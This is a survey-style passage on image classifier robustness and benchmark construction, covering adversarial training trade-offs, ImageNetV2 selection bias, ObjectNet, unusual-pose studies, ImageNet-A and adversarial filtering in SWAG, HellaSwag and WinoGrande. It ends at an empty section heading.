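| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017. But when Bunzel collected the data in July 2026, the leaderboard's newest entry was from 2024, so it might not include more recent progress.

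Larger networks and more training data help, but probably not without limit. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), research on CIFAR-10 suggests that scores level off near 90%, partly because some altered images also fool people. The 90% figure must be an extrapolation, since the best measured score is about 75%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used human evaluation to study these limits. If people no longer see the original object in an altered image, its label is wrong, so a perfect score would not be desirable.

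Part of the difference in clean accuracy comes from comparing different types of network. Among networks of the same type, robust ones scored on average 7.9 points lower than ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. The few robust networks that beat their ordinary counterparts did so by at most 0.4 points. Some of the remaining difference may come from other aspects of training, which Bunzel couldn't control.

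Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. Suppose an image contains one strong cue, either +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also contains 10,000 faint cues, each of which averages 0.03 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the faint cues has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each cue by up to 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that has to withstand the attack must rely on the strong cue, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

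This shows that the trade-off can exist, but not that it exists for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds a different one that is accurate and fragile. Adversarial training does not reduce accuracy in that example. Bunzel also cites researchers who think that a better definition of robustness would remove the conflict. The measured losses in accuracy don't settle whether the conflict is unavoidable, because they reflect only current methods.

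Training on altered images can also improve recognition of ordinary ones. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both ordinary and altered digits, its error rate on ordinary MNIST digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is only ten fewer errors on 10,000 images. A larger network trained on both averaged 0.78% over five training runs, compared with 1.14% without altered images, although the researchers had also changed when training stopped.

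AdvProp, which Cihang Xie and coworkers introduced in 2019, did this for ImageNet. They suspected that mixing ordinary and altered images had hurt accuracy because the two kinds have different statistics. Networks commonly rescale their internal signals using averages over a batch of images. AdvProp keeps separate averages for ordinary and altered images but shares nearly all other weights, and at test time the network uses only the averages for ordinary images. This raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, one of the best networks of the time, by 0.7 percentage points. AdvProp uses the altered images as extra training data, rather than to make the network withstand the worst change, which was the aim of Mądry and colleagues.

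### Why this doesn't cover unusual scenes

A robust network gives the same answer for all images within a small distance of a given photograph. Unusual scenes are usually much farther away. Moving a cow from a pasture to a beach changes most of the background by far more than four brightness levels, so we can't predict from robustness within the budget how the network will classify the new picture. Changes that matter little to people can also exceed the budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which some networks failed when researchers shifted or rotated images, and the accuracy of others on CIFAR-10 fell below 10% when the colours changed but the brightness didn't.

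Reznik and colleagues tested four robust ImageNet networks beyond the set limit on image changes. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the networks give different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two answers. Each network's answers matched people's choices on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it differ from another network. A person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

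The four networks' scores had to average 50%, however good the networks were, because the two networks compared on each picture always gave opposite answers and one of them always agreed with the participant. None of the four stood out, though a network that classified the pictures as people do would have scored about 86%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were not measurably closer to people.

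The study included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training had helped. Earlier work that Reznik and colleagues cite suggests it helps somewhat. When researchers made pictures that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, people's judgments tended to match the robust network's. But that advantage doesn't extend to every kind of difficult image. Standard adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs selected because a network misclassified them.

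## New photographs taken under controlled conditions

Scores on a collection such as ImageNet-A partly reflect the weaknesses of the network used to select its photographs. Researchers can avoid this by collecting new photographs without using a model to choose them. They can repeat the procedure behind an existing test set, or tell photographers which objects to use, where to place them and at what angle. If accuracy falls on these photographs, the drop doesn't come from selecting pictures that a model got wrong, though the new pictures may still be harder for other reasons.

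### ImageNetV2: repeating ImageNet's procedure

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from Flickr, ImageNet's source, uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Crowdworkers saw grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given class. The grids also contained original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could compare how often workers selected new and original pictures. They chose ten new pictures per class, 10,000 in all, with selection frequencies (the share of workers who selected each picture) similar to those of the originals.

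Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best network, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for at most about one point of the drop.

Developers had tuned their networks on the same ImageNet pictures for years, so overfitting to those pictures was an obvious suspect. If it were the cause, newer networks should have lost more than older ones, because they came from more rounds of tuning. But the ranking of the networks hardly changed, and a straight line fits their scores well:

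$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{accuracy}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old photographs came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting could still have lowered every network's accuracy by the same amount. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network fell almost exactly on the line relating old and new accuracy for ordinary networks, so its resistance to tiny changes in an image gave it no visible advantage on new photographs.

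The researchers suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder, and made two more test sets from the same Flickr pool to check.

| How they chose the ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selection frequencies matched to ImageNet's | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any picture with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The pictures with the highest frequency | 93% | +2.1 points |

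A seemingly minor data-cleaning decision changed accuracy by 14 points. The original pictures had an average selection frequency of 71%, so the matched set seemed, if anything, slightly easier than ImageNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the new ImageNet test set was harder than the original because Recht and colleagues had estimated how often workers would say an image matched its label from only about ten workers for most images. They compare the problem to sorting coins. Suppose one pile holds two-headed coins and another holds fair coins. Someone flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time, about one in 1,024. The kept coins have the same record as the two-headed ones, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips.

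Similarly, a photograph that 70% of all workers would select gets at least nine votes out of ten about 15% of the time. The unfiltered Flickr pool contains more such photographs than ImageNet, whose makers had already removed most of them. In a simplified model, the selection frequencies in the new set are a mixture of those in ImageNet and those in the pool:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+k}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{k}{n+k}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

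Here $n$ is the number of workers per picture, and $k$ depends on how widely the frequencies vary. The researchers use $k = 4$ as an illustration. With that value and ten workers per picture, 29% of the new set is effectively drawn at random from the pool.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, reversing the earlier order. Adjusting for the new frequencies reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Frequencies estimated from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and two methods of correcting for this lowered the estimate further, to 4.6 and 3.6 points. Selection bias thus explains between half and two-thirds of the drop, depending on the method.

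Pictures with several objects may explain some of the same drop. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of it to ImageNetV2's higher share of pictures with more than one valid label. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that networks' accuracy on ImageNetV2 falls as the number of valid labels rises. This explanation probably overlaps with selection bias, since workers may be less likely to select a picture that shows other objects besides the named one.

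ImageNetV2 also contains wrong labels, although Recht and colleagues reviewed the pictures by hand. As in ImageNet itself, the wrong labels are concentrated among the pictures that classifiers miss. According to Guo, 67% of the ImageNetV2 pictures that all 66 classifiers missed had a wrong label.

### ObjectNet: household objects at assigned angles

ImageNetV2 still consists of photographs that people wanted to share, which usually show a chair upright, in a room, from a normal height. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, had crowdworkers photograph objects in their own homes instead:

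1. The worker picks an object they own from ten suggestions. The app describes almost all objects in words only, so as not to suggest a typical example.
2. The app randomly assigns one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations.
3. An animated box with labelled sides shows how to turn the object. The worker lines the object up with the box on the phone's screen and takes the picture.
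4. Checkers reject pictures that break the rules, but keep those that are merely hard to recognize.

Nearly 6,000 workers took 95,824 photographs, of which the researchers kept 50,000. In 23% of the submissions, workers who didn't have the object photographed a picture of it on a screen. The final set has 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. It has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the pictures. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide so that researchers can recognize copies in other collections.

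Six networks from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, were tested on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. They scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's photographs than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152, for example, classified 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. Newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap didn't shrink.

By the researchers' measure, rotation mattered most. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for rooms and camera angles. However, they sorted the conditions from best to worst separately for each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if the conditions are equally hard. A class has about 40 photographs per room. At 29% accuracy, the standard error for one room is

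$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{40}} \approx 0.07$$

and the best of four equally hard rooms would beat the worst by about twice that, or 15 points. The true effect of chance is somewhat smaller, because accuracy varies less in classes that the network nearly always or hardly ever recognizes. Still, chance could explain most of the reported gap between rooms, so these figures are poor evidence of which condition mattered most. Experiments that change only the background or only the pose are more reliable.

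Barbu and colleagues also tested whether the network only needed training on this kind of photograph. They made an exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on part of it. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class, to 45% with 16, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points. The features the network had learned from ImageNet were apparently not enough for ObjectNet. But the experiment doesn't rule out that a network could learn better ones, because the researchers retrained only the last layer.

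### Cropping the photographs

Most ObjectNet pictures show a real room, so they often contain objects other than the labelled one. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that a network shouldn't have to guess which one to name. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and tested six networks on the contents of the boxes.

The models scored 20 to 30 points higher on the cropped boxes than on whole photographs. In one case, accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. But Borji's scores for whole photographs were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, whose code wasn't available, so the two studies must have processed the pictures differently. Cropping raised accuracy only about 10 to 15 points above the originally published scores. Borji calculates that even a 30-point gain over those scores would leave accuracy at least 15 points lower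 than on ImageNet.

The drop of 40 to 45 points overstates how often networks fail to recognize an object in an unusual position. Part of the drop occurs because the network has to pick out the right object, or because the object is small in the picture. Some photographs are also mislabeled, and others are very hard for people, such as one of a pet food container that they can identify only by reading the packaging.

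The remaining gap may still underestimate the difference between the datasets. Cropping removes most of the background, which is one of the things ObjectNet was designed to vary. Borji also compared cropped ObjectNet pictures with uncropped ImageNet pictures, although cropping can help on ImageNet too. Guo tried 324 crops of each correctly labelled ImageNet picture that ResNet-50 had misclassified, and for 90% of the pictures at least one crop was classified correctly. Some successes are lucky with so many attempts, but a fair comparison would crop both datasets.

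### Comparing people and networks fairly

People scored about 95% on ObjectNet in a preliminary test with seven participants. They were asked which objects were present in the scene, whereas the networks had to match a single label, so the gap between human and network scores doesn't measure only a difference in vision.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between competence and performance to this problem. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. Yet they look longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall. They drop toys because they can't control their hands well. Firestone thinks researchers should look for similar obstacles before they conclude that a network lacks an ability, and describes three ways to do so:

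- Give the machine human limits. When Elsayed and colleagues blurred the networks' input to imitate the eye, the changes that fooled the networks also influenced people.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle". People would normally never say that, but when Zhou and Firestone made them choose from the networks' labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.
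- Adapt the task to each. People suddenly stop recognizing an object when researchers shrink the visible part of a picture past a certain point, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the parts by testing people. With parts chosen by testing a network, the network's accuracy also dropped suddenly.

Some differences between people and networks remain under these conditions. Nine networks trained to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same did little better than guessing, although people find this trivial. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and blurring people's vision would only have made the task harder for them. Firestone concludes that this difference is probably deep.

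A defender of machines can always suggest another obstacle after a failure, so the approach is useful only if researchers name the obstacle and test what happens when they remove it, as Borji did with cropping.

### Objects in unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and vision models the same pictures and the same two possible answers. They rendered the pictures from 3D models of 51 objects instead of taking new photographs, and left out the background, so any loss of accuracy between two views of an object must come from its pose. In one test, 24 people saw each picture for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise that interrupts further processing. In another, they could look for as long as they liked and took about two seconds on average.

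| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a network could match the vision networks' 67.1% by answering about a third of the questions reliably and guessing on the rest. A language model could score below 50% because the researchers counted any reply other than the two options as wrong.

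This test did consult a model, which makes it harder for networks. The researchers picked 45 of the 96 unusual poses because a network called EfficientNet had failed on them, and offered its wrong answer as the alternative. The five networks scored 54.2% on these poses and 80.0% on the others, while people with unlimited time did about equally well on both. EfficientNet fails on only 14.5% of random poses. If the chosen pictures are typical of their groups, the networks would score about

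$$0.855 \times 80.0\% + 0.145 \times 54.2\% \approx 76\%$$

on random poses. That is 9 points better than the reported average but still far below people.

At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the networks, but they made different mistakes. To measure this, Ollikka and colleagues used error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that two observers both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

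The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's errors. Networks called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while people mostly recognized it from its overall structure. People who saw a jellyfish for 40 milliseconds often took it for a lampshade, but the networks recognized it, possibly from the pattern on its surface. These examples fit the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues found, but the researchers note that confirming it would require changing texture and structure separately. Choosing pictures with EfficientNet may also have made the networks' errors look more alike, since the networks tend to share its weaknesses.

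The extra time evidently helps people with unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people gather more evidence, or that signals travel back and forth between parts of the brain, whereas the vision networks process each picture in a single pass. However, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that networks might not need such feedback for visual reasoning tasks that others had thought required it.

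### Whether data, architecture or training closed the gap

The ObjectNet results of Barbu and colleagues come from networks trained only on ImageNet, so we can't assume they hold for later models trained on far larger collections. The pose experiment included such models, and its results suggest that more pictures alone were not enough. SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion pictures, scored 70.1% on unusual poses, the best of the five vision networks but only 3 points above their average.

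Architecture and training method made no clear difference either. The five networks included convolutional networks and transformers, and some were trained on labelled pictures while others were first trained on unlabelled ones. But five networks are too few to separate the effects of these factors, especially since the researchers chose them from among the most robust of 37.

Learning from pictures and text together may help, since SigLIP and GPT-4o scored about 14 points higher than SWAG, but it isn't enough, because both Claude models did worse than SWAG. Gemini 1.5 Flash practically matched people with unlimited time, so on this small test at least one model had closed the gap by 2024. Ollikka and colleagues can't say why Gemini did so well. It may have compared each suggested name with the picture, as people can, or it may have had different training data.

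A model that recognizes an object in any pose may still fail to identify how the object has turned. Wang, Cai and colleagues tested this in *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) with OR-Bench, which uses real photographs of products on a turntable. Twelve vision-language models were given two or more views of one of 73 objects and answered questions about its rotation. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score.

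| Task | Guessing | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rotation less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 33.3% | 40.3% | 93.3% |
| Is it small, medium or large? | 33.3% | 53.1% | 88.9% |
| Which of nine angles is it? | 11.1% | 34.6% | 56.5% |

In 97.9% of cases, GPT-5.4 could tell whether an object had rotated at all. When Wang and colleagues asked three open models for the exact angle, at least 91.8% of the answers were 0°, 90° or 180°. This hardly changed when they removed the pictures, which suggests that the models were mostly giving angles that are common in text.

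The researchers then looked for the missing information inside the three models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to tell small, medium and large rotations apart. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, the probe scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers, although both used the same internal values. The probe had the advantage of training on the task, so this doesn't show that the models could have answered correctly with a better prompt.

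It does show that the models contained information their answers didn't use, the kind of gap between competence and performance that Firestone describes. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites other work in which a task's extra demands hid a model's abilities. When Wang and colleagues trained a small decoder to extract the rotation and gave the result to the models as text, their average score over all eight OR-Bench tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 points. The best of the three still scored well below people's 81.8%, so unused information explains only part of the difference.

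## Test sets filtered by a model

ObjectNet's photographers followed random instructions without knowing which pictures networks would get wrong. Adversarial filtering instead starts from a large pool of images or questions and discards those that a target model answers correctly or easily. This gives researchers hard items with little effort, but which items remain depends on the target model's weaknesses and on anything else that causes errors, including wrong labels.

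### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used filtering to build ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photographs. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, so that a network couldn't fail just by confusing two breeds of terrier. They took the pictures from websites such as iNaturalist, whose users label their own photographs of animals. For dragonflies, they proceeded as follows:

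1. They downloaded 81,413 pictures that users had labelled as dragonflies.
2. Two versions of the network ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each picture. The researchers removed a picture if the networks got any crop right, or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 pictures.
3. Some mistakes were far more common than others, so the researchers kept at most 15 pictures for each pair of correct and predicted class. This left 1,452 pictures.
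4. Graduate students who had memorized the classes picked 80 clear pictures that fit only one class. With more time, they could have picked hundreds more.

Ordinary networks usually correctly classify at least 90% of ImageNet's own pictures of these 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, the network DenseNet-121 scored about 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would score about 90%, though people who hadn't memorized the classes might do worse.

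Many of the networks' mistakes seem to come from backgrounds. For example, they associate snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They labeled different pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

### What a score near zero means

If researchers keep only the pictures that a target model $A$ gets wrong, the accuracy of another model $B$ on those pictures is

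$$\text{accuracy of } B = \frac{P(B \text{ right and } A \text{ wrong})}{P(A \text{ wrong})}$$

If the two models' errors were unrelated, $B$'s accuracy on the pictures that $A$ gets wrong would equal its usual accuracy. If $B$ failed on all the same pictures as $A$, it would be zero. $A$'s own accuracy on these pictures is always zero, however good $A$ is. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that the standard ResNet-50, the model used to filter ImageNet-A, scores 0.00% on it.

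The scores of other networks are more informative. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%, so the difficulty isn't specific to one training run. Networks of different designs did about as badly, with 1.8% for AlexNet, 2.2% for DenseNet-121 and 2.6% for VGG-16. Guessing among 200 classes would score 0.5%. Since none of these networks helped to select the pictures, their low scores are good evidence of shared weaknesses. In one filtered text dataset, by contrast, BERT's errors didn't reliably carry over to the weaker model GPT-1.

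Transfer doesn't show how common such pictures are. About 11% of the dragonfly pictures passed the ResNet-50 filter, but some of those probably had wrong labels or showed several objects. Transfer is also weaker for some newer designs, such as DeiT-base, a transformer that scored 28.2%. Some of DeiT-base's advantage may come from making different mistakes from ResNet-50 rather than fewer overall.

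### Which remedies helped

Hendrycks and colleagues tried several ways to raise accuracy on ImageNet-A. The first five rows of the table all use ResNet-50 networks.

| Network or change | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ordinary training | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 1.7% |
| Training pictures repainted in the style of artworks | 2.3% |
| CutMix: pasting parts of pictures into other pictures | 7.3% |
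| Pretraining on about 14 million labelled pictures | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-50, a redesign of ResNet-50 | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152, a larger version | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues had made a ResNet-50 rely much more on shape by repainting its training pictures, but this barely helped on ImageNet-A. Reliance on texture is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the failures, at least for this network. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A didn't clearly help with the remaining 20% either.

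Li and colleagues suspected that large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds made the ImageNet-A pictures difficult for networks. They tested this with object detectors, which first find regions that look like objects and then classify each region. With a network called ResNeXt-101, this approach raised accuracy from 7.4% to 22.3%, though the detectors had the advantage of learning from training pictures with boxes drawn around the objects. The background explains only part of the difficulty, because networks did far worse than trained people even when the researchers cropped the pictures by hand.

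The highest score in the study was 53.95%, the best at the time for a system trained only on ImageNet. That system combined a detector with EfficientNet-B7 trained by AdvProp, which uses images with computed changes as extra training data. AdvProp alone had raised EfficientNet-B7's score from 38.1% to 44.7%.

More data also helps. In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) reports large gains on ImageNet-A for networks pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. The largest of these networks still had a shape bias of 42.8%, less than half that of people. Li and colleagues warn that large web collections may contain pictures from the same sources as ImageNet-A.

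These scores date from 2019 to 2021, and leading vision models of 2026 probably do much better. Ambiguous pictures and wrong labels could explain little of the gap between a model with 2% accuracy and the 90% estimated for people, but they could explain most of the remaining errors of a model that reaches 90%.

### SWAG and HellaSwag: filtering the wrong answers

In text, researchers first used filtering to choose wrong answers for multiple-choice questions. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used 113,000 video captions to create questions about what happens next. In one question, a woman sits down at a piano on stage. The right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one wrong ending is that she "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

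A language model wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each caption. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell real endings from machine-written ones by stylistic features such as length and common words. They replaced machine-written endings that a classifier easily recognized with ones that were harder to recognize, and repeated this on new random splits of the data until the classifiers did little better than guessing. Crowdworkers then checked the questions. People scored 88% on the finished dataset and the best model about 59%.

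SWAG appeared in August 2018. In October, *BERT* (2018) reported a score 27.1 points above that of the best model in the SWAG paper and within about two points of the human score.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had scored so well on SWAG. They trained and tested BERT on altered versions of the dataset, where guessing among the four endings would score 25%.

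| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Caption and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

BERT had largely learned to recognize machine-written text, much as hypothesis-only classifiers recognize crowdworkers' habits in SNLI. The style classifiers originally used as filters were too weak to find the patterns that BERT used. A stronger filter alone wouldn't have solved the problem. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% when the researchers used it to filter the same kind of machine-written endings, because those endings were too different from real ones. Its accuracy fell below 30% when the endings came from GPT, a better language model.

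HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and how-to articles on WikiHow. In one wrong ending, a driver should stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. People scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%.

The human score also depends on how the questions were selected. On the video captions, people at first chose the right ending only 60% of the time. The researchers then replaced machine-written endings that crowdworkers found realistic and kept the 25,000 captions on which people agreed most. These changes raised the score on the captions to 94%. This is a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but the human score of 95.6% doesn't measure how well people recognize real endings in general.

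HellaSwag was also hard for models other than BERT-Large, the target of the filtering. The model that had scored 59% on SWAG scored only 33.3% on HellaSwag. BERT-Large was still the best model tested, so filtering doesn't always make the target model score below the others, especially when people replace some of the filtered answers afterwards.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's method needs a machine to write many candidate answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced AFLite, which filters complete questions and so works on existing datasets. They used it on pronoun questions modelled on Winograd schemas, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions, and other workers approved 53,000 of them. AFLite then worked as follows:

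1. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and set these aside. They used RoBERTa to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. They trained 64 linear classifiers to predict the answers from the embeddings. Each classifier learned from a different random sample of 10,000 questions and predicted the answers to the rest.
3. They gave each question $i$ a predictability score:

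$$\tilde{p}(i) = \frac{\text{number of correct predictions for } i}{\text{number of predictions for } i}$$

4. They removed up to 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as the scores were at least 0.75.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 on the remaining questions until fewer than 500 qualified for removal.

For example, if 40 of the 50 classifiers that hadn't trained on a question predicted its answer correctly, its score would be 0.8 and AFLite could remove it. The classifiers are simple and RoBERTa computes the embeddings only once, so the procedure is fast.

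AFLite removed a question about a monkey that played with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". The positive word "exciting" goes with the thing the monkey liked, and many questions share this pattern. AFLite kept a question in which Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school". The researchers did not have to describe the pattern in advance, unlike those who built HANS around a suspected rule.

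Filtering left 12,282 questions, about a quarter of those given to AFLite. It also separated many pairs, because it could remove one twin and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues write that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues put the figure at slightly more than half. A question without its twin lacks the protection against shortcuts that pairing gives Winograd schemas. Kocijan and colleagues add that many of the filtered questions don't meet the conditions for a Winograd schema.

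People scored 94.0% on the filtered test set, using the majority answer of three crowdworkers. RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on 40,938 questions, most of which AFLite had removed from the benchmark. It did no better than guessing when it trained only on the 9,248 training questions that AFLite kept, but it scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the larger set. Training on the removed questions therefore helped RoBERTa answer the remaining ones, so the removed questions probably included useful examples as well as shortcuts.

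| System | WinoGrande score |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 2019 | 79.1% |
| UNICORN, by 2022 | 91.2% |
| GPT-4, 2023, with a few worked examples | 87.5% |
| People, 2019 | 94.0% |

By 2022, UNICORN scored nearly as well as people. Kocijan and colleagues mention this score as an example of success "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". GPT-4's score, which Gevers and colleagues cite, isn't strictly comparable, partly because it may come from the validation set. That set has public answers, unlike the test set.

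### WinoWhat: the same questions in other words

Later models may still use shortcuts in WinoGrande, which was filtered against RoBERTa in 2019. Gevers and colleagues tested this with WinoWhat, a reworded version of WinoGrande's validation set. They used language models to generate candidate sentences and checked them by hand. They moved the blank to the end of each sentence and dropped 82 questions that broke the rules for Winograd schemas.

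| Model | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| OPT 66B | 0.69 | 0.58 |

All the open models tested did worse on the reworded questions than on the originals. The evidence suggests that memorized answers don't explain the drop. Only 22 of the original questions, 1.7%, appeared in the LLaMA 1 models' training data, and those models were not significantly better on them. None appeared in the Pythia models' training data, yet their accuracy fell too. Most models also lost accuracy on 100 reworded questions from the test set, whose answers aren't public.

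Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande scores overestimate reasoning. However, moving the blank also changed how they scored the models. For the original sentences, they compared the probability a model gave the words after the blank with each option filled in. For the reworded sentences, they compared the probabilities of the two options themselves, which can favour the more common word. They acknowledge that this may explain the drop. They could have separated the two effects by using the same scoring method for both versions.

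The rewording may also have made some questions worse. Three annotators checked a sample of 100, and only 85 were accepted by all three. There are no human scores for the reworded questions, so it's unclear how much less accurate people would be on them.

### Filtering makes questions harder for people too

In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI and other established datasets. They filtered SNLI with embeddings from three models of increasing strength, then tested RoBERTa and people on each version.

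| Model used to filter SNLI | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 71.4% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 62.6% | 77.8% |

Even filtering with ESIM, a much weaker model, produced a set that was harder for RoBERTa. Filtering also made the training set smaller, but this explains little of RoBERTa's drop in score. RoBERTa scored 88.3% on ordinary test questions after training on a random set the same size as the smallest filtered one.

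The strictest filter reduced shortcuts in the hypothesis but didn't eliminate them. The accuracy of a version of RoBERTa given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above the roughly 33% expected from guessing. The human score fell by about 10 points. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that the filter also removes questions that are simply easy. When a model answers a question correctly, the filter doesn't distinguish between using a shortcut and understanding the sentences.

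AFLite was also used to filter ImageNet, keeping 40% of the pictures, and EfficientNet-B7's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.5%. ImageNet-A is much harder because it keeps only the hardest pictures from a far larger pool, whereas AFLite removes the easiest pictures and keeps moderately difficult ones.

Filtering can also improve training data. After training on a third of SNLI chosen by AFLite, RoBERTa scored 46.3% on the HANS pairs where the subsequence rule gives the wrong answer. It scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on a random third.

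### Does filtering allow a fair comparison?

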